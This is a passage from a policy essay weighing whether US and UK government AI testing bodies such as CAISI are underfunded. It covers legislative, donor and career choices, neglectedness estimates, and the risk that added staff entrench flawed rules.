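
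Companies can also reduce their own safety work without outside approval. The largest AI companies have weakened key safety commitments as their models became more powerful, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). The article covers the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), in which Anthropic's C+ was the highest grade and xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, and its grades are judgements. But if a company's ranking can fall that far between two editions, its own safety work is a weak reason for a government to employ fewer testers.

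### A legislature, a donor and a job-seeker

A legislature can decide whether to spend another $69 million a year without proving neglect. It has to ask whether the money would prevent more than $69 million of harm a year, and whether another programme would use it better. At $10 million per life, the increase pays for itself if it prevents an average of seven deaths a year, or lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe that kills a million people by about 1 in 145,000. Many members of Congress would find that easy to believe, but the same is true of other cheap precautions that compete for the same money, such as better security for hospital computers.

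Legislators can also ease the limits that make money less useful by raising pay, giving testers a right of access and funding a centre for several years at once. Because they decide the whole budget, they should judge the increase from $15 million to $26 million or $84 million as a whole, rather than by the value of the next dollar. IFP suggests moving funds within the roughly $1.1 billion account that pays for NIST's laboratories, about 70 percent of which is flexible. This would cost taxpayers nothing extra, but the other laboratories would have to give up some of their work.

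Donors face a different choice, since a charity generally cannot add to a regulator's payroll. IFP supports a bill, the EPIC Act, that would create a NIST Foundation through which philanthropies could pay for fellowships and partnerships at centres like CAISI. Until it passes, donors can mainly fund outside evaluators, training for people who might join government, or advocacy for a larger budget, though American tax law limits what private foundations can spend on lobbying.

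If a $1 million advocacy campaign raised the chance of a $69 million increase in the centre's funding by five percentage points, it would produce about $3.5 million of expected public spending. It would break even at about 1.5 points, provided the public money does as much good per dollar as the donor's alternative. But the centre already has prominent supporters, including OpenAI, which has asked policymakers to give the centre more money, according to ABC News. One more campaign may therefore change the odds by much less than five points.

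The growth of philanthropy should also lower a donor's estimate of the value of giving more. Growth in funding from $168 million to $1 billion would cut the value of Coefficient Giving's next dollar by five-sixths if the set of tasks stayed the same. But the set of tasks has probably grown, because more capable models create new problems. Coefficient Giving says it keeps finding projects worth backing and that its staff time is the main limit. It also argues that money today is worth more than money in two years, because organisations need time to hire.

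A shortage of people makes AI oversight more attractive to someone choosing a career but less attractive to a donor, because extra money is useless without people to hire. A good evaluator who accepts a civil service salary eases that shortage, but may also displace another candidate or leave a charity that needed them as much.

Neglect matters less than it used to in choosing between governance work and technical alignment work, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Rough estimates put about 300 people in technical AI safety and 100 in non-technical work in 2022, and about 600 and 500 in 2025. If returns were logarithmic and the two fields otherwise equal, an extra person would have been three times as valuable in non-technical work as in technical work in 2022, but only 1.2 times as valuable in 2025. On 80,000 Hours' scale, an exceptional personal fit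 is worth ten times as much as a reasonable one, so someone who is clearly better at one kind of work should usually do it. The two paths also overlap, because testing models for a government needs technical skill.

### Is the small size deliberate?

In its framework, 80,000 Hours counts neglect as a good sign only if others are neglecting the problem for bad reasons. The United States may have a small centre because its government considered the matter and preferred light oversight. ABC News reported that in September President Trump asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact.

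This explains why the United States has no AI inspectors, and a ratio based on resident bank examiners cannot show that Congress overlooked AI inspection. It explains the size of the testing centre, CAISI, less well. The administration asked for nearly twice CAISI's current resources, and the sponsor of the House bill thinks even $20 million a year is too little. City Journal's *Keep the Mission, Expand the Resources* (2026), published by a free-market think tank, says the centre has the right focus but needs more capacity. They mostly accept the light approach but still consider the centre too small for it.

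### Is the gap already closing?

Public oversight bodies are growing. Their future budgets matter more than their current ones to a donor or job-seeker whose help will take a year or two to have an effect. If CAISI gets $27 million and returns are logarithmic, the next dollar will be worth 44 percent less than it is now. The draft Great American AI Act would authorise $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, according to Tech Jacks Solutions. Britain has promised UK AISI another £120 million, and the EU AI Office is hiring.

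Most of this growth in the United States is still on paper, because an authorisation supplies no money. In May the House Appropriations Committee considered a bill that would cut NIST by $160 million, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related* (2026). That is more than ten times CAISI's budget. The objection is much more convincing for Britain, where the institute already has a large budget and more is on the way. A donor who wants to strengthen public testing can therefore expect to achieve more by pushing for a bigger American budget than a bigger British one, unless an American increase is politically hopeless.

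### Could more staff make things worse?

Researchers still disagree about how to measure the dangers of AI, so some early rules will be wrong. A larger agency can make a bad rule harder to remove. Staff who have spent years running one test have a reason to defend it, and companies that have paid to comply may welcome the burden the rule puts on new rivals.

If there were a one in five chance that extra staff would entrench bad rules that do as much harm as good rules do good, the expected benefit of hiring would fall by 40 percent rather than 20, because the bad outcome removes a gain and adds a loss. The expected benefit would disappear only if the chance reached one half.

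The danger is greatest for staff who administer fixed licensing rules. It is much smaller for those who build and run tests, since they may be the first to notice that a rule measures the wrong thing, but only if they are free to say so. CAISSI has stopped publishing its findings, and its officials have been asked to report informally to the White House. Under those conditions, adding staff could make decisions that officials made for other reasons seem technically justified. Congress could attach conditions to any new money, such as regular publication and expiry dates for rules, which would cost little compared with the staff.
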